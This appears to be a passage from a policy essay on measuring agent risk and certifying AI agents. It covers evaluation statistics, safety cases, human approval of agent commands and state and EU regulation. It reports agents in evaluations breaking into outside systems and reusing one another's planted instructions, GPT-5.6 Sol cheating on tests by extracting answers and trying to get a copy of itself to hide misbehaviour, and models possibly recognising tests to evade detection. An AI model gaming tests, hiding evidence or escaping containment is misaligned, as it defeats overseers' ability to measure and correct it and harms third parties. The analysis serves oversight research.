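| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% is a pooled rate that depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it does not describe any one of them. A test of Mythos 5 alone would have produced 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs affected one another. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and material, and later agents found and used them.

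The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs faulty instructions implied that it had no legitimate solution. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way with correct ones.

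To turn the 8% into a deployment risk, an assessor would need the share of real sessions that resemble the test and the share of bad actions that the filters miss. Suppose people start a million sessions a day, one in 100,000 resembles the test, and the filters stop nine bad actions in ten. The expected number of incidents is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.08 a day

or one every 12 or 13 days. If one session in 1,000 resembles the test, there are eight incidents a day. The interval from 4% to 15% covers a factor of about four, while the guess about real sessions changes the answer by a factor of 100. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

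The test is much better evidence that the hazard exists, because one clear case is enough to add it to the list of hazards. The test also revealed weak monitoring. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it three days later through general network security, then stopped everything within about an hour. In the worst case, the last safeguard was a software maintainer who had never agreed to supervise an agent.

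### One model and three results

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for instance to extract source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts:

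| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. For example, if a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% under the first rule, 50% under the second (three out of six) and 70% under the third. Tasks of that length are then beyond its time horizon, exactly at it or well within it, depending on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the strict rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos.

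The right rule depends on the question being asked. For an employer who wants finished work, a stolen answer is a failure. A safety assessor has more reason to worry about a model that can steal answers than about one that just fails, so scoring the two alike makes the first look safer than it is. Reporting the rate of cheating separately would be better, though undetected cheating would still count as success.

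METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement. A time horizon measures how much a model can do, so even an accurate one would not show how often the model would do harm.

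### Tests that a model may recognise

A brake works the same way on a test track as on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, ran more cleanly in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests. A language model might learn in training to detect tests and behave differently in them, even if no one intended it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises four tests in five, the assessor will measure 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

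METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the visibility of these faults reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This makes monitoring much harder. When a taxi fleet's violations fall, the cars have probably improved. A retrained agent could test clean because it has improved or because it has learned to hide its faults, and if it would test clean in either case, the result doesn't help overseers tell which has happened.

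One partial remedy is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises hiding this reasoning from automated graders during training so that models don't learn to disguise it. OpenAI also suggests tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking progress above a set limit, though this would depend on detecting when models recognise a test.

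### How developers decide instead

Developers lack a usable rate of harm, so they mostly base their decisions on what a model can do. A frontier safety policy commits a company to stronger precautions once its most advanced models can do particular dangerous things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies, the first from September 2023. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes as the ability to cause severe real-world harm if someone misuses the model.

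These thresholds can force disruptive decisions. Once OpenAI had determined that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required its strictest security for all work on the model. According to OpenAI, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing how often Astra would cause harm. A capability threshold is like a rule that sets a car's safety requirements by its top speed. Top speed is a sensible guide to how bad an accident could be, but it doesn't show how often accidents will happen once the safeguards are in place.

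The judgement about safeguards is qualitative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach, a standard as vague as "no unreasonable risk". An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

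On 28 September OpenAI proposed something closer to the procedure for vehicles. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the model is already acting while it learns. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports these requirements:

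- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto.
- The leader of the training run is answerable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
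- Auditors get enough access to check the safety case.

This is a good list because the decision makers get an objection that hasn't been toned down and have the power to refuse. But several vetoes provide less protection than they seem to. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 88% of the time. If all three rely on the same incomplete document, the chance may stay near 50%. The reviewers also work for a company that falls behind its competitors whenever it stops.

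OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case applies to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers can describe the context of a training run, such as a closed network and a known set of tasks, but not that of an agent on sale to the public. The September guidelines do not cover deployment.

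Dissent also depends on people feeling free to speak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they did before. OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, as reported in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whoever is right, the next person to write a dissent report will probably think about the case.

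### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for a time and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It concluded that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, is not enough by itself to contain a highly capable model.

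Another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

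OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. This shows that a developer can withhold its own product at considerable cost. But OpenAI wrote the standards, judged the model against them and will decide when the model passes. Waymo, by contrast, has to persuade California's DMV before its driverless taxis can return to the freeways.

Both the Hugging Face breach and the AISI incident happened during tests, so an authority that looked only at the finished product would have missed them. To outsiders, an agent that can reach the internet during an evaluation is already in use, although certification is usually based on the assumption that testing is the safe stage and the public is exposed to the risk after approval. This is a strong argument for applying safety cases to training and testing, even if the first versions are rough.

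### People who approve an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user is then the human overseer, and a company might count this approval as a safeguard. How much it reduces risk depends on how often users refuse dangerous requests.

Users who review an agent's actions can face many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and mentions hundreds of prompts in a session. At ten seconds each, 300 prompts would take 50 minutes. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some incidents were in both groups.

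Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. To measure how often users approve dangerous requests, someone has to include some on purpose and count the refusals.

Anthropic did this, and the software site Hyrax reports the results. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it starts from a much lower level. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time.

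On these figures, human approval stops about a seventh of dangerous commands. Adding a person to the classifier would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to about 9.5%, if the person's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. The comparison comes from a company that was making automated review the default, and the result depends on which dangerous commands it chose. Still, even if the true share people stop were three times as high, they would miss most dangerous commands. The classifier is also a learned component, so its reliability needs separate evidence, particularly against attackers who write commands to fool it.

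Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action, because the request may not contain the information the user needs. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list and, an hour later, to upload a file called "report". Each request looks harmless on its own, but the combination can cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about approvals of this kind. It cites research from the same year showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them, and that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

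Overseers who watch an agent work still need to check its requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, those who watched the output and interrupted when necessary looked less closely at requests for approval. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had missed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a program that learns from past approvals which actions to allow may learn what people approved when they were tired.

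A better design would ask overseers to approve fewer, more important actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, forbidding some altogether, and making mistakes reversible. A deleted file can be restored from a backup even if no one noticed the deletion at the time, but a sent email or payment can't be recalled, so those deserve a person's attention.

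People may also judge whole plans better than they judge single commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, and Hyrax concludes from this that they read plans carefully. That is plausible, but the 39% does not measure safety, because users may reject a plan for being inefficient or missing the point.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of each action, standing rules that users write in plain language, and automated review. For each method, it measures how often the agent finishes the required work, how often the method blocks actions outside the task, how many prompts users see and how much time they spend. This is a fairer test than looking at blocked actions alone, which would favour a system that blocks everything.

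### Outside checks

Most outside checks on frontier developers are recent or still to come. Tam's *United States* describes the White House accord that leading companies signed in September 2026 as part of a voluntary, industry-led approach, and notes that the bills in Congress have not become law. Several states have gone further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the new registry.

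| Authority | Requirement | From |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year | 2028 |
| California | Auditors must register, but developers need not hire one | January 2029 |

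California's governor has ordered officials to bring some of the auditor deadlines forward by about a year. On 18 November the state also published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict or withdraw one that poses a systemic risk. These are powers to intervene, like NHTSA's power over cars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. Covering internal use matters because of where the 2026 incidents happened.

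A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised in its safety framework. If the company promised little, it can pass even if its agent is dangerous. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism after the Nimrod accident.

Outside evaluators could learn more by working inside the companies. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access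 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic gives METR nearly the same access as an employee, but withholds information such as the designs of its models.

OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions in METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report that depended on confidential information. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

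Proposals for federal law differ most on when the government may step in. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review developers. The government could halt a model only by showing a federal court that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. This standard is far higher than the one for Waymo's freeway ban, which didn't require a collision.

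OpenAI has suggested capability limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

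### Whether to certify agents now

The case for certifying agents now is that they already affect people who never consented, including the open-source maintainer in the AISI incident and the organisations that OpenAI had to notify. Waiting for good statistics may not help, because each new model makes some of the old evidence obsolete. Certification could also produce the missing data if approval depended on reporting tasks as well as incidents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants mandatory national rules and would rather act than wait for perfect policy (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

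The case against certification is that a certificate would imply knowledge that nobody has. Under a law that refused approval to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by METR's usual scoring rule and failed by the other two. A company could gain approval by arguing about scoring, and its customers might then drop their own precautions because the agent was certified. Early rules are also hard to remove. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. It presents California's law, which makes companies disclose evidence and lets public bodies check it, as a way to ease that dilemma.

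The objection is convincing against a general certificate that an agent is safe for any task on the open internet, but much weaker against approval for a narrow use. An agent that edits one company's code, has no internet access and keeps a backup of every file has something like an operating domain. An authority could test whether the backups work, whether the logs are complete and how quickly the agent stops on command. It could also have other models try to break out of its restricted environment. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the formula used for miles without a death would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeds, though only for attackers no more capable than those in the test.

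How much this would achieve depends on what customers want. If most of the value of agents comes from letting them browse, send messages and spend money, few people will choose the version that an authority can certify. The authority would then have to restrict the uncertified version, or accept that certification covers only a small part of the risk.
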